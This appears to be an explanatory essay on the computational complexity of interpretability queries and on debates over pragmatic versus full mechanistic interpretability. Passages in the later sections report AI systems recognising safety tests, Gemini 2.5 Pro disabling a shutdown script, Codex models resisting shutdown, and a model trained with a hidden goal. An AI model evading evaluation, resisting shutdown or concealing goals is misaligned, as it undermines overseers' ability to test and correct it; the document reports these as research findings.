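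Whether a polynomial-time algorithm could solve an NP-hard problem with only a few errors depends on how many errors are allowed. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains the known limits. If the number of n-bit instances the algorithm gets wrong is at most polynomial in n, then P = NP.

That standard is extremely demanding. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and an error limit of n^3 allows only a billion mistakes among them. An algorithm that failed on one string in a million would make about 10^295 mistakes, so this theorem does not rule it out.

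Hemaspaandra and Williams report other consequences for algorithms with more errors. If an algorithm made about n^(log n) errors, roughly 10^30 at a length of 1,000 bits, every problem in NP would have an algorithm much faster than anyone expects, though not necessarily a polynomial one. An algorithm whose error count grows more slowly than 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero would make the hierarchy of classes above NP collapse to a fixed level, which few theorists believe happens.

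Beyond that point, some NP-complete problems do have such algorithms. We can construct one of these problems by adding a long string of ones to the end of every instance of a hard problem. Hardly any strings of a given length then have the right form, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is rarely wrong. The number of errors therefore depends on how we write instances down, and an algorithm that makes few errors may not be useful.

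### Questions with fast algorithms

Neuroscientists have long looked for "gnostic" or "grandmother" neurons, which respond to one particular concept. In the version that Adolfi and colleagues study, we are given two sets of inputs, such as pictures with and without dogs, and a threshold. We want to find at least k neurons that reach the threshold on every picture with a dog and stay below it on every other picture. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, 2,000 runs of the network are enough, because each run shows the activations of all the neurons. We can judge each neuron separately, so we don't have to search through combinations of neurons.

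A neuron that passes the test may still have no influence on the network's answer. We can also require that silencing the neuron changes the behaviour, and the problem stays easy, since checking this only takes some extra runs for each neuron. The result also covers only the pictures in the two sets, so the neuron may respond to other things too, such as wolves.

Checking robustness on a given input is feasible when the set of neurons being tested is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets to remove, however large the rest of the network is, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the set. This could help researchers check whether neurons outside a proposed circuit can take over when others fail.

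The most useful of the easy queries may be the quasi-minimal circuit, a faithful circuit with at least one part, called a breaking point, whose removal we know would break it. An example network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how to find one. It has two on/off switches and six parts:

- v1 copies the second switch.
- v2 and v3 both copy the first switch.
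- v4 and v5 are both 1 when exactly one switch is on.
- v6 is always 0.

The network combines the parts by XOR, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. v2 and v3 cancel out, as do v4 and v5, so the output always equals the second switch. A circuit counts as faithful here if it gives the right output for all four settings of the switches.

To find a quasi-minimal circuit, put the parts in any order and imagine removing them one at a time until nothing is left:

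| Parts removed | Parts left | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6 | yes |
| 1 | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | yes |
| 2 | v1, v2, v3, v4 | no |
| 3 | v1, v2, v3 | yes |
| 4 | v1, v2 | no |
| 5 | v1 | yes |
| 6 | none | no |

The algorithm tests only two rows. The whole network is already known to be faithful and the empty one unfaithful, so the algorithm starts with the middle row, which has three parts removed. That circuit is faithful, so the algorithm next tests a row between three and six removals, the one with four. That circuit is unfaithful. The two tested circuits differ only in v3, so the algorithm returns v1, v2 and v3 as the circuit and v3 as the breaking point.

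This works because the algorithm always keeps track of a faithful circuit and an unfaithful one further down the list. Somewhere between them, removing a single part must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Each test halves the distance between the two circuits, so a network with n parts needs about log₂ n tests, or 20 for a million parts. The rows in the example switch back and forth between faithful and unfaithful, but the search needs only one place where "yes" changes to "no". If the last circuit on the list is faithful, there may be no breaking point, but then the search has already reached the smallest circuit on its list.

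For patching, the same method goes from no neurons patched to all of them patched, looking for the single neuron whose patching changes the answer.

The definition is easy to satisfy, though, since even the whole network qualifies, with its output neuron as the breaking point. The algorithm may return something better, depending on luck and on the order in which it removes neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing that order by the neurons' weights or gradients. In the example, a test with five parts removed instead of four would have led to v1 alone.

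### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, and their network has an example of each.

| Kind | Definition | Example | What could still be smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is a breaking point | All six parts | v6 can go |
| Locally minimal | Every part is a breaking point | v1, v2, v3 | v2 and v3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v2, v4 | v1 alone is faithful |
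| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer parts | v1 | Nothing |

Earlier sections called a cardinally minimal circuit the "smallest circuit". Adolfi and colleagues use "minimal" to mean subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the circuit of v1 to v5, but each of those five parts is a breaking point, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

An obvious way to get a small circuit is to go through the parts and remove each one the circuit doesn't need. One pass through n parts takes n tests and finds a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed takes up to about n^2 tests and gives a locally minimal circuit. In the XOR network, this method stops at v1 to v5 whatever the order, because v6 is the only part that can be removed by itself. That circuit is five times as large as the smallest one. The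 binary search did better with two tests because it can skip over unfaithful circuits.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of a well-known automated method that also tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the behaviour little. They argue that the method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can be useful even though they may contain superfluous parts. This is plausible, and the XOR network shows how superfluous parts can remain.

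Local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If we could remove several parts together and keep the circuit faithful, putting back all but one of them would also leave it faithful, so that one part could have been removed alone. Under monotonicity, a single pass with n tests therefore gives a subset-minimal circuit. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, since v1 is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not.

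The smallest circuit can be hard to find even when a network is monotonic. The friendship network is monotonic on input 1, because all its connections are positive and extra neurons can only raise the output. In the earlier example with five people, the chain from Q to T gave a faithful circuit of nine neurons. This circuit is subset-minimal, because removing any of its neurons breaks it, but the clique of P, Q and R gives a circuit of eight. A single pass can easily end at the chain, and finding the clique is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size without monotonicity.

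### Proving that a part is unnecessary

Checking whether something can be removed safely can be hard even if there is only one candidate for removal. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows this for the inputs of a fixed system, such as sensors or form fields, rather than for neurons. An input is unnecessary if the other inputs always determine the system's decision. If the system is given as a compact circuit and every combination of input values can occur, checking whether a given input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, even if the system has only two possible decisions.

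The difficulty lies in proving that an input can be dropped. Keeping every input requires no proof, and two cases that differ only in one input but lead to different decisions are enough to show that this input must be kept.

Simas illustrates the difference between testing and proving with a classifier of handwritten digits that reads each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. For all 4^16 possible images, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks are needed. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of images that shows that the block is needed. The classifier is a decision tree, so the proof could compare its branches instead of checking every image.

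Approximation does not help much in the general case. Simas proves that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the smallest sufficient number of inputs can be off by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the length of the system's description.

Inputs are simpler than neurons in one respect. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set, made up of the inputs that can change the decision by themselves. Neurons can have several minimal circuits. The XOR network has five subset-minimal ones, which are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Inputs can also have several minimal sufficient sets when some combinations never occur. If two switches are always in the same position, for example, a system can read either one. With such restrictions on the inputs, choosing a sufficient set within a size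 limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like the global circuit problem.

Checking a single neuron is just as hard as checking a single input. Suppose a network determines whether its input satisfies a list of 3-SAT conditions. We can add a neuron that is always active, so that the network outputs 1 when the input satisfies the list and the new neuron is active, and 0 otherwise. Removing that neuron makes the output always 0, which changes the answer on some input exactly when the list has a solution.

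This argument also shows that global robustness is not fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the tested set, unless P = NP, because the problem is already coNP-hard for a set of one neuron. Adolfi and colleagues leave this case open in their table of results, and their algorithm for the global version works only if the network also has few inputs. For one given input, by contrast, running the network once with the neuron and once without it shows whether removing it changes the answer.

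## Explaining a single decision, and how the type of model matters

Someone whose loan application was rejected by a model is more likely to ask which facts in the application decided the outcome, or what would have to change for the outcome to be different, than which neurons were responsible. The first two questions are about the model's inputs, or features. We can ask them about any model, with or without neurons, so we can use them to compare neural networks with simpler models.

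Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady income, owns a home and has a guarantor. It approves the loan if the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two. The model approves a loan for Ana, who has all three, and rejects Ben, who has none.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For Ana, income and home together are a sufficient reason, and so are income and guarantor. No single feature is enough, so her smallest sufficient reasons have two features. For Ben, the lack of a steady income is a sufficient reason by itself.

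The minimum change required is the smallest number of features we must change to reverse the decision. It is one for Ana, who would be turned down without her income, and two for Ben, who would need an income and either a home or a guarantor to be approved.

Testing a circuit on a given input takes one run, but a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values the remaining features can take, even though it explains only one decision.

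### Trees, linear models and networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses such queries to examine the common belief that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. It defines one type of model as more interpretable than another with respect to a query if answering the query for the first type falls in a lower complexity class.

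Each type of model in the comparison can express the lender's rule. A decision tree checks one feature at a time. It rejects applicants without an income, approves those with an income and a home, and approves those with an income but no home only if they have a guarantor. A linear model gives two points for an income and one each for a home and a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least three points. A multilayer perceptron can compute the same rule.

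| Query | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change required? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

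We can find the minimum change in a tree by going through each endpoint with the opposite decision and counting how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach it. The lender's tree has two endpoints that reject. Ana would reach one if only her income changed, and the other if both her home and guarantor answers changed, so the minimum is one.

A sufficient reason must rule out both of these endpoints. Fixing Ana's income rules out one, and fixing either her home or her guarantor rules out the other. A large tree can have many such endpoints, and one feature may rule out several of them. Choosing the fewest features that rule them all out is NP-hard.

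The choice is easy for a linear model, because we can fix the features in order of their weight. Fixing Ana's income guarantees two points, and also fixing her home guarantees the three she needs. Counting is harder, because many combinations of weights can pass the threshold, but it is still feasible if the weights are small whole numbers. With 100 features worth up to 1,000 points each, no total exceeds 100,000, so a program can tabulate how many combinations give each total in about 10 million steps.

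Neural networks are hard to explain because their neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT, so a network can represent any list of 3-SAT conditions. If such a network answers "no" on some input, that answer holds with no features fixed exactly when the list has no solution.

In every row of the table, the tree is in a lower class than the network. Under this definition, trees are therefore provably more interpretable than networks, if the classes differ as most theorists expect. Linear models are also in a lower class than networks in every row except counting. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since each is easier for one of the queries.

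However, the theorem measures running time relative to the size of the model, and a decision tree can be far larger than a network that computes the same function. For example, a network with 30 neurons in one hidden layer, between the input and output, can compute whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. A decision tree has to check all 30 switches on every path, so it has more than a billion endpoints.

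Most definitions of interpretability tie it to human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition. A sufficient reason with 500 features is hard for a person to take in, even if an algorithm finds it quickly.

### One hidden layer is enough

The hardness results for networks in the table already hold for a small, fixed number of layers, so the queries fall into the same classes for shallow and deep networks. Using parameterised complexity, however, Barceló and colleagues found that the minimum change query is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the precision of the weights is limited and an assumption similar to the one about W[1] and W[2] holds.

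Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Their proof adapts the friendship network from the section on small faithful circuits. Each person is now an input feature, and the friendship neurons form the hidden layer.

In the example with five people, all the inputs are on, and the network outputs 1 only if at least three friendships are active. Fixing P, Q and R keeps their three friendships active whatever the values of S and T. Any other three people share at most two friendships, so switching off the remaining inputs changes the output. A sufficient reason with three features is therefore a clique of three. A network without a hidden layer is a linear model, for which the query takes polynomial time. Adding one hidden layer makes the query hard.

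The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger set is acceptable. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find a sufficient reason for a network with n features whose size is within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest. For 10,000 features, √n is 100.

### One set of features for every decision

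We can also look for a set of features that determines the model's decision on every input, not just one. For circuits, this global query was harder than the local one. For features, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that the global query is easier for decision trees and neural networks. Going from local to global lowers the complexity of finding the smallest set from NP-complete to polynomial time for trees, and from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks. For linear models, it raises the complexity from polynomial time to coNP-complete.

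The global query is easier for trees and networks because, as in Simas's work, there is only one minimal set. It consists of the features that can each change some decision on their own, so we can test them separately instead of searching through combinations.

For a linear model, that test is itself hard. With whole-number weights, a feature worth one point matters only if some combination of the others is exactly one point short of the threshold. The lender's guarantor feature matters because an income alone gives two points, one short of the threshold. With hundreds of large weights, the test amounts to finding numbers on a list that add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

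The global answer may not be very informative. In the lender's model it is all three features, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) observe in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that such sets often include nearly every feature. They also study a looser version, in which the chosen features only have to determine the decision with a given probability.

For a single decision, this probability can fall when we fix more features. Suppose Carla owns a home and has a guarantor but no income, so the model rejects her. The model rejects five of the eight possible applicants, but only two of the four who own a home. If all eight are equally likely, fixing the home feature lowers the probability of rejection from 5/8 to 1/2.

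Fixing another feature never lowers the probability averaged over all applicants. This monotonicity is why parts of a circuit could safely be removed one at a time, and features can be too. If the average is over a fixed data set, Bassan and colleagues can find, in polynomial time, a set from which no feature can be dropped, even for a neural network. For a single decision, finding such a set is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The global guarantee covers only the average over the data, so the chosen features may not settle a particular person's case.

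### When two simple models are harder than one

A sufficient reason for an image's classification is a set of pixels that guarantees that classification whatever the other pixels are, even if the resulting image is nonsense. The explanation can therefore be much larger than if it only had to hold for realistic images. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers adding a second model to detect realistic inputs, and ignoring every input it rejects.

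The query can then become as hard as explaining the detector. If a decision tree classifies the images and a neural network is the detector, finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete instead of solvable in polynomial time. This is because a tree can give one answer for a particular image and the opposite answer for all others. The minimum change is then the distance to the nearest other realistic image, which depends only on the detector.

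When a decision tree is the detector for another tree, the query stays in the same complexity class, because the two trees can be merged into one without an exponential increase in size. A linear detector can make the query harder for a linear model. One can require a total of at least 1,000 and the other a total of at most 1,000, so together they require exactly 1,000. Meeting an exact total is the subset-sum problem again, so finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete.

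Ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, have a similar problem. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even with just two linear models. For any fixed number of decision trees, both this check and computing the minimum change take polynomial time, because every input ends up at one endpoint in each tree and an algorithm can go through the combinations of endpoints.

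An ensemble of three trees with 100 endpoints each has a million possible combinations of endpoints, while an ensemble of 100 trees with eight endpoints each has 2^300. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, as it is for a single tree.

### Adding up separate effects

A generalised additive model is more flexible than a linear model but still treats each feature separately. Each feature has its own curve, which maps the feature's value to a score, and the model adds up the scores. Age, for example, could count in an applicant's favour up to 50 and against them after that, which a linear model's single weight for age cannot express.

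To find the smallest sufficient reason, we need to know how much each feature could lower the total if it changed. We can then fix the features that could lower it the most, as in a linear model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this takes polynomial time if each feature has only a few possible values, or if the curves are splines, which are made of polynomial pieces.

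If neural networks compute the curves and the features can take a wide range of values, the query is coNP-hard, because finding the lowest point of even one curve can be hard. A number with 300 binary digits can hold as much information as 300 on/off switches, and a network can process each digit separately. Rounding each feature to a few levels avoids this problem but ignores differences within a level.

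*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the neural curves. It uses verifiers, programs that can prove a network's output stays above a given value over a whole range of inputs. The algorithm narrows down the lowest point of each curve until it can rank the features, then uses binary search to find how many it has to fix.

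For 1,000 features, that search takes about 10 further checks. The usual method for general networks needs about 1,000 and finds only a set from which no single feature can be dropped. In experiments, the new algorithm was faster and found smaller sets. Verification is still NP-hard in general, but much of it now involves small networks with one input each.

### What a tractable model gives up

These results support choosing a model according to the questions people will ask about it. A single tree suits a lender who has to tell applicants what to change, while a linear or additive model is better for giving the shortest sufficient reason. The lender's own rule can be written exactly in either form.

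No additive model can compute the function of the three-neuron network from the first section, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Suppose an additive model outputs 1 when the total score is at least T. The two inputs with one switch on must each score at least T, so their scores add up to at least 2T. The input with both switches on and the input with both off must each score less than T, so their scores add up to less than 2T. But the two sums are equal, because each includes both switches' scores for "on" and for "off".

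Checking a sufficient reason is hard for any type of model that can compactly represent every list of 3-SAT conditions, for the same reason as in neural networks. So unless P = NP, a type of model that always allows a fast, exact check cannot represent all of these lists compactly.

The amount of accuracy lost this way depends on the task, and the theorems do not measure it. The loss is likely to be large for language, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it, and a model that scores each word separately cannot represent that. Bassan and colleagues see a central challenge in designing models that are expressive and accurate but still allow efficient, provable explanations.

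## The view that researchers should ask for less than a full explanation

Some researchers recommend asking for less than a full explanation of a neural network, for different reasons. Adolfi and colleagues start from their own theorems, which show that many exact questions about neural networks are computationally hard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, draws on the team's disappointing experience with ambitious methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a very large model has any explanation short enough for a person to understand.

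### Six ways to change a hard question

A hardness theorem applies to one precisely stated question, and a slightly different question may be easy. Adolfi and colleagues therefore write that their results "should not paralyze" interpretability research, and they suggest six ways to continue:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Find out which feature of the problem makes it hard | Testing robustness on a given input is feasible if the set of neurons under test is small |
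| Design a new query | Ask for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of the smallest one |
| Approximate the output | Accept a circuit whose output is close to the network's |
| Ask a more abstract question | Ask whether a network looks up a value by its name, not which neurons are involved |
| Describe the structure of real networks | Look for redundancy in trained networks that an algorithm could exploit |
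| Compare architectures | Find out which questions are easier for decision trees than for neural networks |

Designing a new query starts with what people want to do with the answer. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour may not need the smallest circuit for it, only a neuron whose removal has the right effect. Removing the breaking point of a quasi-minimal circuit breaks the circuit, but it may not switch off the behaviour, because the rest of the network can compensate. Suppose two neurons both copy the same switch, and the output is 1 if either of them is active. A circuit with only one of these neurons is faithful, and removing that neuron breaks the circuit but doesn't change the full network's output, because the other copy is still there. A necessary circuit would avoid this problem, but small ones are hard to find.

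Experimenters already approximate the output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as predicting whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it deletes parts of a model to get the smallest circuit it can with a loss of 0.15. The loss is lower when the right answer gets a higher probability, and a circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86% on every prompt would have a loss of 0.15. But the loss is an average over prompts, so it can hide large errors. A circuit with the same loss could give the right answer a probability of almost 100% on 95 prompts out of 100 and only 5% on the other five.

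Another of these tasks shows what a more abstract question might look like. The model has to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, which depends on whether the code created the variable as a set or as a string. The circuit copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set, then later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Adolfi and colleagues suggest asking about such mechanisms, in which a network looks up a value by a key. They have no theorems about these questions, so the answers may not be easier to compute, though they would be easier to understand.

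Researchers can also compare architectures experimentally. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares the circuits in weight-sparse models with a circuit that other researchers found in 2022 for a simple language task. The older circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and leaves out the perceptron layers. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite even, because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one.

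Changing the question can make it tractable without making the answer useful. For example, the whole network counts as a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues advise designing queries for a well-defined use, but leave others to decide which uses matter.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The Google DeepMind team's programme starts from that decision. The team used to aim for complete reverse engineering, an account of everything a network computes and how. It now picks problems that could affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, goes well. The team cannot experiment on future models, so it measures its progress on proxy tasks, similar problems in today's models.

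Much of the team's argument comes from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a recognisable meaning. They scored the method by how accurately a few features could reproduce the activations. Nanda (2025) recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve such scores without learning much about whether the technique was useful.

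The team learned more when it tried to use the features for practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from them would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were good at revealing unexpected things, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and that simpler methods work better when they do. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

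Another influential case was Anthropic's safety testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. When they subtracted the difference between the two, called a steering vector, from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Computing this vector takes two runs of the model and a subtraction, with no search through groups of neurons, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test.

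The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. This explanation may not carry over to other models, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions later work in which some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

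Google DeepMind also lists obstacles to complete reverse engineering:

- Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap.
- When researchers disable one part, other parts can compensate, which makes the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- Models now reason at length, choose words partly at random and use outside tools, so a single run of the network is only a small part of what happens.
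- Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and bigger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over.

The team's impression is that networks have some clear structure behind their main behaviours, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Its successes came from the clear structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

The team argues that most interpretability researchers would achieve more by working on something else, but does not claim that any question is too hard for fast algorithms. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised him as saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The post is more cautious and says that complete reverse engineering might still work with enough time and investment.

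Either argument could also fail without the other. If P equalled NP and a fast algorithm found the smallest circuit for any behaviour, someone would still have to decide which behaviours to study and what the circuits meant. A heuristic method that gave good explanations of today's largest models would remove much of the team's reason for changing course, even though every hardness theorem would still hold.

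The team's approach does resemble the move from global to local questions. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security hole into important code, for example, the team wants to know whether the model was scheming or confused. It does not try to prove that no input would make the model scheme. Local questions can be NP-hard too, but an investigator needs only enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

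### Whether a terabyte can fit into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models with the weather and the human mind, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because they have too many individual parts. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. They think such a large reduction is unlikely, and add that if it were possible, the model could probably be far smaller and more efficient.

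Hendrycks and Hiscott call the task "intractable", and they worry that there may be no short answer at all, in which case unlimited computing power would not help. This differs from the technical sense used in earlier sections, where the hardness theorems apply even when a short answer exists, as when a friendship network contains a small faithful circuit that is hard to find.

Some networks have no short description. Suppose a network stores a table of a million random yes/no answers. There are 2^1,000,000 such tables but fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The network's answer in any given case is easy to find, but a full description of the network would almost certainly be about as long as the table.

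A trained model is not a random table, though, so the size of its file sets only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. Behavior that has a short description may also still need a large or slow model. For example, given the rules of chess, "always choose a move that leads to the best result you can force" completely defines a perfect player. Working out the moves from this sentence would take far too long, so a program that plays well in practice needs much more. But the sentence describes only what the player does, and mechanistic interpretability is supposed to explain how the player does it.

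The one-paragraph limit comes from human memory. A complete 100-megabyte explanation would be 10,000 times smaller than the model but as long as about a hundred thick novels. People could look up the parts they needed. An algorithm could use the whole explanation, which is closer to what the Alignment Research Center hopes for. A commenter on Gao's post objects that looking up a part is not enough, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

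The argument of Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore depends on both the claim that a full explanation of a model can't be made short and the claim that people can't hold a long one in memory. The argument is much stronger for whole models than for single behaviours. The circuit of about 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement, described in an earlier section, is already a short explanation of one such behaviour.

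Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that people can compress a model a great deal by describing its main features. They worry that this leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where failures are often most dangerous. They also cite the poor track record of interpretability research. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed responsible for a certain task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is evidence that the explanation was incomplete, but a method can fail to find a short explanation even if there is one.

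Instead, they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers look for a pattern that corresponds to honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a similar tool, so in practice this advice is close to the Google DeepMind team's. But a single pattern for honesty is also a very compressed description, and it can miss edge cases just as a simple circuit can.

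### The rare cases that a partial answer leaves out

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks that full understanding is still worth pursuing. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why the fix works or when it will stop working. A deeper understanding of a model might help people notice that a safety method was working for the wrong reason, or predict which changes would break it.

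This matters most for rare behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model built to answer chosen questions about the original. To judge explanations, we have to specify which ones to consider, how often each question comes up and how to measure errors. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one question out of a million, an explanation that omits it can still have an almost perfect average score.

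Investigating incidents has a related weakness, because someone must first notice one. If a model behaves well until one rare and serious opportunity to misbehave arises, investigators have nothing to study beforehand. Google DeepMind's team could look for warning signs in tests, but the model might recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Full understanding would solve this problem, but nobody has achieved it for a large model. Gao concedes that it may be impossible. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One test replaces a model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive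 and sometimes intractable. Until someone completes such an analysis, ambitious research also produces partial explanations, which can miss the same rare cases.

Curiosity-driven research might still produce discoveries that a task-driven programme would not. The Google DeepMind team recommends about two weeks of open-ended exploration before researchers look for a task that confirms the value of their findings. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team replies that this objection may be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do.

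### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A method can also succeed at a proxy task without solving the problem the task stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that lied without announcing it. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from their real goal and to test their methods on other kinds of data.

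Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this advice does not go far enough. They say a good score supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would produce the same score but fail in the situation that matters. They cite the detectors built from sparse autoencoders that failed on unfamiliar data. The training data had not determined which features would remain reliable, so good performance on similar data was weak evidence that the detectors would work elsewhere.

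The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is ambiguous in the same way. Subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from recognising the tests and so revealed its usual behaviour. But the vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. Both explanations predict a higher rate of misbehaviour in the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the second unlikely but worth checking. One check would be to subtract the vector in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If the model misbehaved more there too, a loss of test awareness could not be the whole explanation.

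Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one explanation, so that others can check them. Researchers would then know which failures to expect if an assumption is false. The standard is demanding, and they admit that guarantees about what a model would have done under a different intervention are exceptionally difficult to obtain. The autoencoder failure is also partly evidence for proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's team changed its mind about the method because it had tested detectors on unfamiliar data. The earlier scores for reproducing activations had not shown the problem.

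*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises another concern, that interpretability methods have the extra burden of working with a model's internals but must compete on the same tasks as methods that do not. Research then survives if it scored well, even if it explained little. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also favours methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, but acknowledges that this could narrow the field. Google DeepMind's team tries to avoid this by also accepting tasks that test understanding directly. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. This task was still easier than the real problem, because the teams received a data set that included some of the documents used to instil the goal, which a good text search could find.

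## The view that trained networks are easier than the worst case

The friendship network exists only for a proof and does nothing useful. The networks that people want to understand are trained on structured data such as photographs or text, so they may be much easier to search than the worst case.

An average-case theorem would describe how long an algorithm takes on most networks drawn from some distribution. The distribution of trained networks depends on the architecture, the data and the random starting weights, and nobody can yet describe it well enough to prove much about circuit search. The case that trained networks are easier than the worst case therefore rests on an analogy with other hard problems, a theory about what training produces, and experiments.

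### The precedent of satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is the general version of 3-SAT, with conditions of any length, and it is also NP-complete. Yet engineers routinely check chip designs and software with satisfiability solvers, which often handle formulas with millions of variables.

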